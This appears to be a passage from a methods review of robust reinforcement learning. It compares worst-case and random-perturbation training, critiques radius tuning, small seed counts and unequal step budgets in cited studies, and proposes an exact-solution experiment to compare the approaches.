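At a radius of 0.1, worst-case design lowers the cost in the worst model by slightly more than it raises the cost in the nominal one, and both changes are below 2% of the total cost. At 0.4, the reduction is three to four times the increase, because the nominal controller comes close to instability at a = 1.5. The random design achieves 60% of that reduction with 7% of the increase. It also avoids overcorrecting when the model error is in the other direction. If a is 0.7, the worst-case-optimal controller has a cost of 2.56, compared with 1.49 for the nominal one.

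Random perturbation has this effect because costs rise steeply near instability, so a few bad models raise the average a lot. In the mountain example, returns are linear in q, so random values of q centred on 0.05 would leave each route's average return unchanged, and the walker would still take the ledge. Someone who needs a return of at least 7 at every q up to 0.1 would have to optimise for the worst case, which selects the path.

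An adversary is also useful for testing policies. Gu and colleagues used a large language model to choose false observations for a simulated four-legged robot, and these reduced the return more than uniform random noise over a similar range. A policy that passes a test with random disturbances may still fail under a disturbance that responds to its behaviour. This is a reason to search for the worst model when evaluating a policy, even one trained without an adversary.

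### Tuning and seeds

One objection to robust methods is that they have an extra setting, the radius, which researchers may adjust until the results look good. Herremans and colleagues raised the radius by hand until performance in the unperturbed environment collapsed, then lowered the limit on disagreement between models, and repeated this until they gained no more robustness. For the hopper, they settled on a radius of 0.06. Values of 0.045 and 0.075 worked about as well, but performance declined at 0.12. A designer without access to perturbed environments could not tune the method this way.

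Every learning algorithm has settings to tune, and random perturbation needs a range just as worst-case training needs a radius. But tuning on perturbed environments gives a robust method information about the true model that the nominal agent never receives. This objection is weakest against Xie and colleagues, who found similar gains with three radii that differ by a factor of five, including in models not used for training.

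The small number of seeds is harder to excuse, because adding more takes only computing time. Xie and colleagues trained each type of policy three times. With three runs per method, a difference of 2 months is statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if the standard deviation between runs is below about 0.9 months, whereas a difference of 7 months is significant with a standard deviation of up to about 3. Their evidence for the gain is therefore much stronger than their estimate of the robust policies' loss under the nominal model. That loss was 2.2 months at the smallest training radius, 1.6 at the middle one and 1.9 at the largest, an irregular pattern that could easily be due to chance. With twenty runs per method, a difference of 2 months would be significant with a standard deviation of up to 3.1.

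Unequal training is another possible cause of differences. In *RobustRLlib*, two methods that train against false observations used about 5 million steps, while the standard algorithm they build on used 2 million. *RobustRLlib* justifies this by noting that the original experiments on these methods used the same numbers. This makes the results comparable with earlier work, but does not show how much the standard algorithm would have gained from 3 million more steps.

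### An experiment that could settle the dispute

None of these experiments compares an exact nominal policy, a policy trained on random models and a worst-case-optimal policy under small errors. A decisive one would start with problems that a computer can solve exactly, such as grids with a few thousand states, and include four policies for each:

- a nominal policy that is optimal from every state;
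- the policy with the best average return over random models in a set;
- the worst-case-optimal policy for the same set;
- a network trained in the nominal model by an ordinary learning algorithm.

The researchers would derive the set of models from a limited sample of data before seeing any test results. They would repeat the comparison at several radii, starting below the one at which the worst-case-optimal policy first differs from the nominal policy. At each radius, they would test each policy on random models inside the set, the worst model in the set for that policy, and models just outside the set. They would report the full curve of return against perturbation size, including the return with no perturbation, and the regret, which they can compute because every test model can be solved exactly. Repeating the comparison with trained networks, equal numbers of steps and at least twenty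 seeds would show whether the results carry over to larger problems.

If the exact nominal policy performed about as well as the worst-case-optimal one at small radii but the trained network did worse, the problem would be ordinary training rather than the nominal objective. If the exact nominal policy also did worse but the policy for random models did not, the designer would need varied models but no adversary. The results would favour worst-case optimisation if its policy clearly outperformed both the exact nominal policy and the policy for random models on new models inside the set, at radii that the data supported and with little loss of performance in the nominal model.
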